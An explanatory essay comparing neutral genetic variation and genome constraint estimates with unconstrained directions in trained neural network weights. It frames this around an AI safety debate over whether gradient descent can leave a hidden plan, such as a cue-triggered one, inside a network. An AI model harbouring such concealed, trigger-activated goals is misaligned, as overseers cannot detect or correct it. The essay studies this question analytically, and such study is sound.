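# Neutral genetic variation and unconstrained directions in the weights of trained neural networks

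## What is being compared, and which claim depends on it?

Neutral genetic variation is variation in DNA that doesn't affect how well its carriers survive and reproduce. Two bacteria can differ at many places in their genomes and do equally well, so natural selection favours neither. An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is an automatic search for weights that score well on a set of examples. After training, many changes to the weights similarly leave the score unchanged.

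Biologists have argued about how much of the genome is unconstrained in this way since Motoo Kimura proposed the neutral theory of molecular evolution in 1968. For neural networks, the same question bears on a dispute in AI safety about whether a trained network can contain machinery that does nothing for its training score, such as a hidden plan, or whether training removes it. The comparison is an analogy rather than a finding of either field, and understanding it requires the basic terms of both.

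### Genotype, phenotype and fitness

An organism's genotype is its DNA sequence, or the part of it a biologist is studying. Its phenotype is the body, chemistry and behaviour that the genotype and environment together produce. A genotype's fitness is the average number of offspring its carriers leave, usually relative to the rest of the population.

Selection acts on the genotype only through the phenotype and fitness. A mutation changes the DNA, and if its carriers leave more offspring than their neighbours, the new variant tends to spread. No step in this process calculates in advance which letter of the sequence would be worth changing. Each organism provides one noisy result, its number of offspring, and that number counts for or against all of its genes, including those that did not affect it.

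Some mutations change a gene without changing the protein it codes for. Cells read DNA three letters at a time when they build proteins, and GAA and GAG both code for the same building block, glutamic acid. A mutation from GAA to GAG therefore leaves the protein unchanged and, in the simplest case, doesn't affect fitness either, which makes it a neutral mutation. Its frequency in the population still changes from one generation to the next, but only by chance, a process biologists call genetic drift.

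### Weights, loss and exact credit

The counterpart of fitness in a neural network is the training loss, a number computed from the network's outputs on the training data, where lower is better. Here, "objective" means only this number, not what the designers hoped for. Weight space has one dimension for each weight, so each point in it is one complete setting of the network's weights, and training moves the network from point to point.

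Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss at the current weights to choose each step. Each weight has a derivative, the rate at which the loss changes when only that weight changes. The full list of derivatives is the gradient, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all of it in one backward sweep through the network. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) describes gradient descent as a loop that runs backpropagation, changes the weights by a small step, and repeats until performance stops improving.

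This can be seen in a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then multiplies the result by w₂, so the output is w₂ × w₁ × input. The training data contain one example, with input 2 and correct output 6, and the loss is the squared error. The weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, so the first multiplication gives 2, the output is 4, and the loss is (4 − 6)² = 4.

Backpropagation starts at the loss and works back. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (4 − 6) = −4 for each unit of output. Raising w₂ by one unit raises the output by 2, because w₂ multiplies a middle value of 2, so the derivative for w₂ is −4 × 2 = −8. Raising w₁ by one unit raises the middle value by 2, and w₂ doubles that, so the derivative for w₁ is −4 × 4 = −16. Both derivatives are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and a small change in w₁ has twice the effect of the same change in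 w₂. For example, moving w₁ alone from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss by 0.158, close to the 0.16 that the derivative predicts. Gradient descent then moves each weight in the direction opposite to its derivative. If each weight moves by one hundredth of its derivative, the weights become 1.16 and 2.08, and the loss drops from 4 to about 1.38.

"Exact credit" means that each weight gets its own derivative, here −16 and −8, without sampling error. But a derivative describes only the slope at the present point, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of a large move, and it is exact only for the examples used to compute it. Real training sets are too big to process at every step, so the usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch each time. Suppose a network has a single weight of 1 and two training examples, input 1 with answer 3 and input 2 with answer 6. The derivative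 is −4 for the first example and −16 for the second, which average to −10 over the whole data set. If each batch holds one example, SGD computes that example's derivative exactly, but uses it as a noisy estimate of the average.

A derivative can also be zero when the loss is high. Suppose the two-weight chain has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The output is 0 and the loss is 36, but the derivative for w₁ is zero because w₁ is multiplied by w₂, so changing w₁ alone has no effect on the output. This step therefore leaves w₁ unchanged. The zero derivative is temporary here, because w₂ has a derivative of −24 and does change. After one step w₂ is 0.24, and the derivative for w₁ is about −5.3.

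Other zeros last. Take a network with two inputs side by side, whose output is w₁ times the first input plus w₂ times the second, and suppose that the second input happens to be 0 in every training example. The derivative for w₂ is then zero at every step, for every batch and at every value of w₂. Plain gradient descent will bring w₁ to the value that fits the data and leave w₂ wherever it started. The axis of w₂ is a free direction, a direction in weight space along which the training loss does not change. (In practice researchers also count directions along which it changes too little to matter, at some stated tolerance.)

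### The claim

Belrose's essay contains an early version of the claim at issue. She writes that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick", since everything the network computes is used to calculate the gradient. If an AI is secretly planning to kill its user, she argues, gradient descent will almost surely make such planning less likely. This is because gradient descent tends towards the simplest solution that performs well, and a murder plot does nothing to improve the ratings people give the system.

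A few months later Quintin Pope and Belrose restated the argument in an essay, *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), but gave a different reason. They now say that the circuitry behind the secret plot "can be dismantled and reconfigured into circuits that directly improve performance", a passage the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes in his critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. A network has a limited number of weights, so using some for the plot leaves fewer for improving performance.

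The contrast with evolution comes from a comment by cfoster0 on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), by So8res (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Soares had used evolution as a warning, since selection for reproduction produced creatures that like ice cream. cfoster0 replied that evolution selects genomes and affects minds only indirectly, through how those genomes shape what an organism later learns and does in an environment that also influences the result, which leaves a great deal of "slack". In cfoster0's view, SGD instead "acts directly on cognitive content (associations, reflexes, decision-weights), without slack or added indirection", so whoever controls the training data can shape the circuits as they wish.

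Slack, in cfoster0's sense, is the distance between what is selected and the mind that results. Free directions are those along which changing the weights has no effect on the loss. A method could have no slack and still leave many directions free. In the two-input network above, for example, gradient descent acts on w₂ as directly as it acts on w₁.

Byrnes and Belrose also disagree about how widely the claim applies. Byrnes points out that a person can harbour a secret desire for years, while thinking millions of other thoughts, without the brain necessarily overwriting it. He guesses that the brain edits desires with a cruder learning rule than gradient descent, so the argument would not apply to a brain-like AI. Belrose replied under Byrnes's post that the argument does not depend on today's language models and holds wherever developers align a system by "white-box optimization", where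 a white box is a system whose internals are fully open to reading and editing. Byrnes accepts that anyone with a language model's files can inspect every weight and run gradient descent on it, but he doubts that this access brings understanding. It might still take decades to give a satisfying account of why the model answered "apple" and not "banana".

In the worked example, gradient descent "notices" a plot when the loss has a nonzero derivative with respect to some of the weights behind the plot. The claim is then that exact credit makes a network's internals track its objective, in the sense that they are there because they lower the loss. Pope and Belrose's sentence about reusable circuitry does not depend on the stronger reading, in which the internals represent or pursue the objective.

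A large set of free directions seems to threaten even the weaker reading. Gradient descent moves a weight only when its derivative is nonzero, and machinery that lies wholly along free directions always has a derivative of zero, even when it is computed exactly. If most of weight space around a trained network is like the w₂ axis, the network has room for a good deal that the objective never favored, much as a genome has room for sequence that selection never favored.

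Pope and Belrose can answer this by pointing to the word "reconfigured". If weights could be reconfigured to do useful work, they are not free in every direction, because some change to them would lower the loss. But that change need not begin with a small step that lowers the loss. When both weights of the two-weight chain are zero, the loss is 36 and better settings exist, yet both derivatives are zero because changing either weight alone has no effect. Training normally starts from random weights and so avoids that particular trap, but the example shows that the argument has to assume that a small change to unused weights can usually lower the loss.

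### Three kinds of freedom

How serious the threat is depends on what varies along the free directions, and the word "free" covers at least three situations.

Different weights can give the same function. In the two-weight chain, any pair of weights whose product is 3 triples the input, so 1 and 3 give the same output as 6 and ½ for every possible input, including those not seen in training. On a plot of one weight against the other, these pairs form a curve along which the loss stays at zero. The genetic counterpart is the change from GAA to GAG, which alters the DNA but not the protein. A network can have a very large number of free directions of this kind without any room in them for a hidden plan, because moving along the curve only changes how the multiplication is split between the two weights.

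Networks can also have the same training loss but behave differently on other inputs. The two-input network fits its data equally well with w₂ = 0 and with w₂ = 100, because the second input was always 0 in training. If the second input is 1, the two outputs differ by 100. Similarly, some people inherit a faulty form of the enzyme butyrylcholinesterase and stay healthy until an anaesthetist gives them the muscle relaxant succinylcholine. The paralysis, which should pass in minutes, then lasts for hours. A plan triggered only by a cue absent from the training data would also belong in this category, provided that the mechanism behind it really is inactive until the cue appears.

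In the remaining case, two networks behave the same but work differently inside. Suppose a network takes two switches as input, each 1 for on and 0 for off, and must output 1 if exactly one is on and 0 otherwise. It has two hidden units, intermediate steps that each compute a sum and replace any negative result with zero. In one version, the first unit adds the switches, the second adds them and subtracts 1, and the output is the first unit minus twice the second. In another version, one unit subtracts the second switch from the first, the other does the reverse, and the output is their sum. Both versions answer correctly in all four cases. The hidden units in the first version give the number of switches that are on, but when only one is on, they don't show which. The second version's hidden units do identify that switch, though they don't give a count.

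The claim about exact credit concerns internals, so this last freedom would matter to it even if tests had settled every question about behaviour. This case is not sharply separate from the previous one, though. If both switches are set to one half, which no real switch would be, the first version outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so whether the two networks behave alike depends on which inputs count.

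## How much of a genome does natural selection hold in place?

Geneticists estimate how much of a genome is free to vary by working out how fast DNA should change where selection does not act on it, then looking for stretches that have changed more slowly. The expected rate comes from the neutral theory, which Kimura developed to explain why proteins seemed to be changing too fast.

### What the neutral theory claims

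In the 1960s biochemists began comparing the amino acids, or building blocks, of the same protein in different species. In *Evolutionary Rate at the Molecular Level* (1968), Kimura extrapolated from the differences in a few proteins, such as haemoglobin, to the whole mammalian genome. He concluded that a mammalian species replaces about one DNA letter every two years. In such a replacement, called a substitution, a new variant appears in one individual and spreads through its descendants until the whole species carries it.

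That looked too fast for natural selection. When selection replaces one variant with another, carriers of the old variant die early or leave fewer offspring, and a population can sustain only a limited amount of this loss. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had put the limit at roughly one substitution every 300 generations. Kimura proposed that most substitutions require no such loss, because neither variant is better than the other and genetic drift alone determines which one spreads. Other geneticists soon questioned Haldane's limit, since a single early death can remove many inferior variants at once, and Kimura's theory now rests mainly on other evidence.

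Jack King and Thomas Jukes supplied some of the evidence a year later in *Non-Darwinian Evolution* (1969). They pointed out, for example, that amino acids with more three-letter codes in DNA tend to be more common in proteins, as expected if many changes were random. Proteins also change fastest where the exact sequence matters least. Fibrinopeptides, short fragments that the body cuts off and discards when blood clots, evolve very quickly. Kimura and Tomoko Ohta estimated that the surface of haemoglobin changes almost ten times faster than the pockets that hold its iron.

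The neutral theory is about molecular evolution, and it is compatible with selection having shaped eyes and wings. It is also compatible with many mutations being harmful, because selection removes most of those quickly and they contribute little to the differences between species. Beneficial mutations occur too, but under the theory they account for a small share of substitutions.

### The rate of neutral change

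Suppose a population has N individuals, each with two copies of a gene, for a total of 2N copies. If each copy has a probability u of acquiring a new neutral mutation in each generation, the population gains 2Nu such mutations per generation.

Most soon disappear by chance. To find the fraction that spread to the whole population, or "fix", imagine looking back from the distant future. Every copy of the gene will then descend from just one of today's 2N copies. Without selection, each of today's copies has the same chance of being that ancestor, so a new neutral mutation has a probability of 1/(2N) of fixing. The rate of neutral substitution is therefore

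2Nu × 1/(2N) = u.

Population size cancels out of the substitution rate. A population of 10,000 with u = 0.00001 gains an average of 0.2 new neutral mutations per generation, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of fixing, which gives one substitution every 100,000 generations. A population of a million gains 20 per generation, but each has only a 1 in 2 million chance of fixing, so the rate is the same.

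Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011) call this result one of the most elegant in population genetics, but they also point out that it works well only for mutations that have negligible effects in every environment and alongside every other combination of genes. Many mutations are only conditionally neutral, meaning they make no difference until another mutation elsewhere in the genome changes their effect. Similarly, the first weight in the two-weight network had no effect on the loss until the second moved away from zero.

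The result also lets geneticists estimate constraint from the speed of evolution. If selection removes four out of five mutations in a stretch of DNA and the fifth is neutral, the stretch will change at one fifth of the rate of unconstrained DNA. Conversely, a region that has changed at one fifth of the neutral rate has probably lost about 80% of its mutations to selection, provided that it mutates as often as the DNA used for comparison and few of its substitutions were beneficial.

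### When selection is too weak to matter

So far mutations have been either neutral or harmful enough for selection to remove them, but many fall in between. Geneticists describe the strength of selection with a selection coefficient, s. If s = −0.001, carriers of one copy of the mutation leave 0.1% fewer offspring on average, and in the simplest model carriers of two copies leave 0.2% fewer. Kimura showed that a single new copy fixes with probability

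P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)),

where e is about 2.718. When s is very close to zero, the top of the fraction is about 2s and the bottom is about 4Ns, so P is 1/(2N), as before.

For a mutation with s = −0.0001 in a population of 10,000, the numerator is about −0.0002 and the denominator is 1 − e⁴, or about −53.6. P is therefore about 0.0000037, compared with 0.00005 for a neutral mutation, so the harmful mutation fixes about 0.07 times as often. The table gives this ratio for other values.

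| Selection coefficient | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.00001 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| −0.0001 | 0.81 | 0.07 | almost 0 |
| −0.001 | 0.07 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The same numbers recur along the diagonals because the ratio depends almost entirely on N times s. A mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by one in 10,000 is close to neutral in a population of 1,000, but has practically no chance of spreading to the whole population when there are 100,000 individuals. N is the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. It's usually much smaller than the number of living individuals.

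Drift can also eliminate beneficial mutations. With N = 10,000, a mutation with s = +0.001 is 40 times as likely to fix as a neutral one, but its chance of fixing is still only 0.2%.

Ohta built her nearly neutral theory on this dependence in 1973 to explain why proteins evolve at similar rates per year in species with very different generation times. If u is a rate per generation, a mouse lineage should accumulate many more changes per century than an elephant lineage. Ohta proposed that most changes to proteins are slightly harmful. Large animals tend to have long generations, and so fewer mutations per year, but they also tend to have small populations, in which drift fixes more of the slightly harmful mutations. The two effects roughly cancel. Changes in noncoding DNA are more often strictly neutral, and their rate does depend on generation time, as the theory predicts.

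Michael Lynch, an evolutionary geneticist, applied the same reasoning to how far selection can refine an organism. For example, each improvement in the accuracy of the enzymes that copy DNA leaves fewer errors to prevent, so the next improvement helps less. Eventually the benefit is so small, roughly one divided by the effective population size, that drift outweighs selection. Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. It implies that species with large populations should have lower mutation rates and more compact genomes, because selection in those species can act on smaller disadvantages.

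The prediction doesn't hold for every kind of error. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* makes more mistakes than baker's yeast when it copies DNA into RNA, the working copy that cells use to build proteins. One explanation is that large populations can also evolve ways to make errors less damaging, which reduces the benefit of avoiding them.

The drift barrier resembles the tolerance that researchers use to decide which directions in weight space count as free. The analogy is loose, since population size sets the barrier, whereas researchers choose the tolerance. Gradient descent on the full data set also has no equivalent of population size. A tiny derivative moves its weight slowly, but in the same direction at every step if its sign stays the same.

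### Measuring constraint in the human genome

To find out which parts of the human genome matter, geneticists compare species and look for places where mutations must have occurred but did not persist. This measures purifying selection, the removal of harmful mutations. The most direct test would be to change a piece of DNA and count the offspring over many generations, but that isn't possible for all three billion letters of human DNA.

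Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, used insertions and deletions, which add or remove DNA letters, to estimate how much of the genome selection has protected. In unconstrained DNA, these changes fall more or less at random, and long gaps between them are rare. If they occurred once every 100 letters on average, for example, only about one gap in 23,000 would be longer than 1,000 letters. Real genomes contain far more long gaps than chance predicts, and the estimate is based on this excess.

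The amount of constrained sequence that Rands and colleagues found depended on which species they compared. Humans share about 111 million letters of it with horses but only about 69 million, or 2.2% of the human genome, with mice. They attribute the difference to turnover, in which a stretch of DNA can gain a function in one lineage or lose it in another. They fitted a model of this process to many pairs of mammals and extrapolated it to the present day, estimating that 8.2% of the human genome is under constraint (95% confidence interval 7.1% to 9.2%).

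This extrapolation depends on strong assumptions, including that the total amount of functional DNA is constant over time and that all the DNA in a category, such as enhancers (which help to switch genes on), turns over at the same rate. Rands and colleagues acknowledge that overestimating turnover would also inflate the 8.2%, and that their confidence interval does not include this source of error. An earlier calculation with their method gave a higher estimate, 10% to 15%, largely because the genomes were poorly aligned.

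Nine years later, the Zoonomia project compared far more species. In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) aligned the genomes of 240 species and scored each position in human DNA by how much less it had changed than expected. They estimated the expected change from ancestral repeats, the remains of DNA sequences that copied themselves around the genome long ago and are now mostly inactive. At least 332 million letters, or 10.7% of the genome, appeared to be under constraint.

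Estimating how much of the genome selection holds in place is easier than identifying which letters it holds. Christmas and colleagues could identify only 101 million such letters, 3.26% of the genome, when they allowed 5% of their identifications to be wrong. Allowing 20% raised the share to 7.56%. About 80% of the 101 million lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins.

Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, gives the Zoonomia total as 11.6%, because he divides the same 332 million letters by a genome of 2.85 billion. He helped produce the 8.2% estimate, and notes that the new total is about a third higher. He also cautions that the method does not account for known differences in mutation rate between large regions of the genome. A region that mutates unusually slowly could look constrained even if selection had no effect on it.

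The two methods measure slightly different things. At some positions in a gene, any of the four DNA letters gives the same protein, but deleting the letter shifts every later group of three letters by one place and usually ruins the protein. A method based on insertions and deletions therefore tends to count that letter as constrained, while one based on replacements tends not to. Rands and colleagues found that 80% to 88% of protein-coding DNA in humans and mice was constrained against insertions and deletions. Christmas and colleagues found constraint at 74.1% of the positions where any replacement changes the amino acid, but at only 18.5% of those where no replacement does.

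### The dispute over 80%

These estimates are far below the 80% of human DNA to which the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE), an international project to map the working parts of the genome, assigned a "biochemical function" in 2012. Many journalists took this to mean the genome contains little "junk".

*Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* explains that ENCODE measured activity by mapping where cells copy DNA into RNA, where regulatory proteins attach to the DNA and how cells package it. The project classed a region as functional if it appeared in any of these maps, and one event in one type of cell was enough. *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders*, a review that summarises the project, counts 147 cell types in the data. A high total is less surprising when each region had so many chances to qualify.

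Critics objected that activity alone does not show that a piece of DNA has a function. On their definition, it has one only if selection has favoured it for what it does. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares inferring function from activity to saying, after a car hits a pedestrian, that the function of the car's hood is to harm pedestrians. Zoonomia's results support the distinction between activity and function. According to Ponting, the project examined 15.6 million places where regulatory proteins attach to human DNA and found that 88% were not conserved.

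Mattick and Dinger (2013) defended ENCODE in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, arguing that estimates based on conservation are circular because researchers assume that old repeats have no function and then use them as the standard for functionless DNA. If many repeats did have functions, they would change more slowly than functionless DNA, and the estimates of constraint would be too low. Rands and colleagues partly answered this objection by finding that insertions and deletions in almost all of these repeats follow the pattern expected without selection. They also got similar estimates of the divergence between species when they used silent positions in genes instead of repeats.

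Mattick and Dinger also argue that regulatory DNA can change a great deal and keep its function, and Rands and colleagues accept that this happens. A regulatory protein may attach at one place near a gene in humans and at a different place near the same gene in mice, with the same effect. Selection can then preserve the DNA's function without preserving its sequence. But this explains only why some functional sequence goes undetected when distant species are compared. It is far from showing that 80% of the genome matters to fitness.

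*Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* gives ENCODE's later, narrower definition of a "functional element" as a sequence that specifies a molecular product or has a biochemical activity with a mechanistic role in regulation. This definition still doesn't require the sequence to affect fitness. Similarly, a hidden unit in a neural network can respond strongly to some inputs without lowering the training loss, so activity alone can't show that the unit arose because it helped reduce the loss.

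### Neutral substitutions and unconstrained sites

The estimate that roughly 90% of the human genome is unconstrained does not by itself show that the neutral theory is right. It describes where changes could occur without harm, and the theory is about the changes that have spread through a species.

A protein can be almost completely constrained even if all its substitutions are neutral. Histone H4, which helps to package DNA, has 102 amino acids, and only two of them differ between peas and cattle. Selection evidently removes nearly every mutation that alters the protein. This is consistent with the neutral theory, because the two changes that persisted may well have been neutral.

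Conversely, most substitutions can be beneficial even when almost all mutations are neutral. Suppose that, in a population of 10,000, one mutation in 200 is beneficial with s = 0.01 and the rest are neutral. By Kimura's formula, the beneficial mutation is about 396 times as likely to fix as a given neutral one, so beneficial mutations would make up about two thirds of all substitutions. A small error in the estimated number of beneficial mutations could therefore change conclusions about the neutral theory, while hardly changing estimates of constraint.

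*Near Neutral Selectionist Theories (NNST) for SARS-CoV-2* also says that the theories disagree about the make-up of substitutions. It adds that all sides agree that most new mutations in a genome are strongly harmful. That may be true of a compact virus, but it cannot be true of the human genome if only about a tenth of it is constrained.

### How many substitutions are adaptive?

In *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection* (2018), Andrew Kern and Matthew Hahn argued that whole-genome data had overturned the claim that Kimura's neutral theory applies universally. They relied partly on the McDonald–Kreitman test, which compares DNA changes that alter an amino acid with "silent" changes, which do not. Suppose that, within a species, a gene has 20 protein-altering variants for every 100 silent ones. If drift alone turned variants into differences between species, those differences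 should show the same ratio. If there are instead 50 protein-altering differences for every 100 silent ones, the extra 30 suggest that selection favoured some of them, and the estimated share due to adaptation is 30 of the 50, or 60%. In fruit flies, such tests have put the share at about half.

Kern and Hahn also emphasised that selection affects neutral DNA near its target. Neighbouring pieces of DNA usually pass to offspring together, so when a beneficial mutation spreads, it carries nearby neutral variants with it and eliminates their alternatives. This could help explain why species with enormous populations have much less genetic variation than the neutral theory predicts.

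Jeffrey Jensen and colleagues replied in 2019 that Kern and Hahn had attacked too simple a version of the neutral theory. Kimura had always given purifying selection a large role, and later versions include its effects on neighbouring DNA. Jensen and colleagues also argued that changes in population size can produce patterns that look like adaptation, so researchers should model those changes and purifying selection before invoking other explanations. The evidence for widespread adaptation is much stronger in fruit flies than in humans.

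Selection on neighbouring DNA reduces variation within a species but leaves the rate of neutral substitution at u, because a spreading mutation carries along whichever neutral variant happens to be beside it. It is therefore a weaker objection to the neutral theory than it might appear. The McDonald–Kreitman test provides a stronger one because it counts the substitutions themselves, but it can mislead. If a population was once smaller, drift may have fixed many slightly harmful mutations that selection would remove today, and the test would wrongly count the excess as adaptive. Beneficial substitutions also need not be adaptations to anything new. *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals* finds that a substantial share of beneficial mutations restore functions that earlier harmful ones had damaged.

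Xukang Shen and colleagues (2022) also challenged the theory in *Synonymous mutations in representative yeast genes are mostly strongly non-neutral*. They edited 21 yeast genes to make thousands of mutant strains and measured how fast the strains grew. Silent mutations, the textbook example of neutral change, slowed growth in about three quarters of cases. If that were typical, geneticists would have been using sites under selection as their neutral standard.

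Leonid Kruglyak and colleagues disputed this in *Insufficient evidence for non-neutrality of synonymous mutations* (2023). One objection was that the unmutated strains had not gone through the same editing procedure as the mutants, so any harm from the procedure would look like an effect of the mutations. Shen and colleagues defended their result, but the mammalian data make it hard to generalise. If most silent mutations were strongly harmful, silent sites should be almost as well conserved as other sites in genes, and in the Zoonomia comparison they are far less conserved. Still, 18.5% of silent sites do show constraint, so not every silent mutation can be treated as neutral.

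Jianzhi Zhang, the senior researcher on the yeast study, has also led work on a puzzle about beneficial mutations, described in *Antagonistic pleiotropy conceals molecular adaptations in changing environments* (Chen and Zhang, 2020). Populations in constant laboratory conditions usually accumulate protein-altering changes faster than silent ones, a sign of widespread adaptation. But comparisons between the genomes of wild species almost always show the opposite.

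In 2025 Zhang's group proposed an explanation called adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy. A mutation has antagonistic pleiotropy if it helps in one environment and harms in another. When conditions keep changing, such a mutation may start to spread but become harmful before it can fix. Selection acts throughout, yet most of the mutations that fix are neutral. According to a commentary, *Deep mutational scans clarify the record of evolution* (2025), simulations and yeast experiments reconcile the many beneficial mutations found in the laboratory with a long-term record that resembles neutrality.

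How well this describes nature depends on how many beneficial mutations become harmful when conditions change. In *Environment-independent distribution of mutational effects emerges from microscopic epistasis*, none of 94 mutations was beneficial in every strain and environment tested, and none was harmful in all of them. But *Antagonistic pleiotropy for carbon use is rare in new mutations* (Sane, Miranda and Agashe, 2018) tested 80 mutations in *E. coli* on different carbon sources and found opposite effects in only 11%, and in about 4% of the beneficial ones. *Differential Regulation of Antagonistic Pleiotropy in Synthetic and Natural Populations* (Yadav, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) found that such trade-offs were abundant in yeast populations bred in the laboratory but absent from natural isolates. Evolution may have removed the trade-offs from the natural strains, so their absence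 there doesn't show that new mutations lack them. The *E. coli* result is harder to reconcile with the model, although a change of food is only one kind of environmental change.

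## How many directions in weight space leave the loss unchanged?

No one has measured the share of directions in a large neural network's weight space that leave the loss unchanged, the way geneticists have estimated the unconstrained share of the human genome. Some of these directions follow from the network's design, and researchers can count these exactly. The others depend on the training data and on how large a change in the loss researchers are willing to ignore.

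### Changes that preserve the whole function

A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that leaves the output the same for every possible input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known examples. The simplest is reordering. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the total that the next layer receives. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 3,072 such units each, so the number of equivalent orderings for a single layer has more than 9,000 digits. But each ordering is a separate point in weight space, so reordering produces copies of a solution and no free directions around it.

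Rescaling does create directions that leave the loss unchanged. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative sums with zero, like the hidden units in the two-switch example. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU doubles its output, and halving the weights out of it cancels the effect. The same works for any positive factor, so each ReLU contributes one free direction, as in the two-weight chain, where only the product of the weights matters. GPT-2 uses a smoother unit for which this doesn't work.

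Most of the directions that leave GPT-2's loss exactly unchanged are in its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a head computes 64 numbers called a query and another 64 called a key. To set how much one token draws on another, the head multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. If the first number in every query doubles and the first number in every key halves, this sum stays the same. More generally, any invertible 64 × 64 matrix can transform the queries without changing the sum if a matching matrix transforms the keys. The matrix's 64² = 4,096 entries can vary independently, which gives 4,096 free directions. Each head has another 4,096 because the weights that read information from other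 tokens and the weights that write the result can compensate for each other in the same way.

GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so the total is

12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648,

or about 1% of its 124 million weights. Biases and normalisation layers add other symmetries, but too few to change the picture.

Zhao and colleagues write that symmetry explains "a significant portion" of the redundancy in modern networks. This is clearly true of some designs. A network that multiplies its input by two 100 × 100 matrices in a row, with nothing in between, has 20,000 weights, and symmetry leaves the loss unchanged along 10,000 directions. In GPT-2 small, symmetry accounts for only a tiny share of the possible directions, so either the total share that leaves the loss unchanged is also tiny or most of those directions have another source.

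Unnoticed exact symmetries probably don't explain the free directions. According to Zhao and colleagues, mathematicians have proved for several network designs that the known symmetries are the only ones, at least under certain conditions. For attention, the proof covers a simplified version, and numerical checks support a similar result for the full one. There are exceptions. For example, if a ReLU's input is never positive, its outgoing weights can change without affecting the network's output. But most other free directions in a network like GPT-2 must change its output on at least some inputs.

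Synonymous mutations, such as the change from GAA to GAG, are similar to symmetries in a network's weights. About a quarter of single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA leave the amino acid unchanged. But protein-coding DNA makes up only a little over 1% of the human genome, so synonymous changes are about 0.3% of all possible single-letter changes. Roughly 90% of the genome appears to be unconstrained, so the redundancy of the genetic code explains very little of the genome's freedom to vary. Symmetry likewise explains few of the directions in which a language model's weights can change without changing the loss, unless the number of those directions is only a few percent of the number of weights.

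Networks with more hidden units than they need have additional directions that leave the loss exactly unchanged. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes an experiment in which 50 networks, each with 10 hidden units, learned to imitate a smaller "teacher" network. All 50 fitted it almost perfectly, and each of their 500 units was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a group whose effects cancelled out. Copies of the same unit can split its outgoing weight in any proportion, so a weight of 3 can become 1 and 2, or 0.5 and 2.5. In a cancelling pair, two units compute the same thing but have opposite outgoing weights, such as 5 and −5, so their incoming weights can change together in any way without affecting the output. Such a pair can be highly active while contributing nothing to the output. A network that has to model real text may have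 few units available for such pairs.

### Counting equations and weights

Each number that a network must reproduce exactly gives one equation that its weights must satisfy. In the two-weight chain, the single training example gives the equation w₁ × w₂ = 3. This is one equation in two unknowns, so its solutions form a one-dimensional curve.

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that if a network has d weights and fits n output numbers exactly, with d larger than n, the set of weights with zero loss generically has dimension d − n. "Generically" means that if a particular data set is an exception, an arbitrarily small change to its correct answers makes the result hold. Each output number the network must fit gives one equation in the weights, and each equation usually reduces the dimension of the set of solutions by one, just as the equation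 for a sphere picks out a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space.

Suppose an image classifier has 10 million weights and learns to produce 10 exact numbers for each of 50,000 images. That makes 500,000 equations, which leave 9.5 million, or 95%, of the dimensions of weight space free. Unlike symmetries, most of these free directions preserve the output only on the training images, so they allow far more variation in behaviour that the objective never tested.

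The theorem assumes that the network is built from smooth functions and that the loss is the squared error or something similar. It doesn't guarantee that the network can reach zero loss. Cooper proved that a network can do so if its last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, which is rare in practice. Cooper adds in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) that much narrower networks can probably reach zero loss too.

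Language models don't meet these conditions. They usually train on cross-entropy loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Cross-entropy is zero only if that probability is exactly 1, which no finite weights can achieve. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I* (2021) excludes this loss from its results for the same reason. In real text, the same words can also continue in different ways, so no model could predict every token with certainty.

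Training Llama 3.1 8B also involves far more equations than unknowns. Meta trained its 8 billion weights on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. Even if each token counted as only one equation, d − n would be about −15 trillion. Such a system generally has no exact solution, so training can only fit the equations approximately.

The compromise can still have free directions. GPT-2 small also trained on far more tokens than it has weights, yet its symmetries alone provide more than a million free directions. Some of the equations may also repeat one another. If the second input of the two-input network is always 0, a million examples constrain w₂ no more than one does. Researchers have to examine the loss around the trained weights to find out how many free directions remain.

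### Measuring curvature

The standard tool for counting these directions is the Hessian, a table with one row and one column for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss's derivative with respect to one weight changes as another weight moves. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each has an eigenvalue that gives the curvature of the loss along it. From a minimum of the loss, moving a short distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λt².

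In the two-weight chain, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, the Hessian is

| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 72 | 24 |
| w₂ | 24 | 8 |

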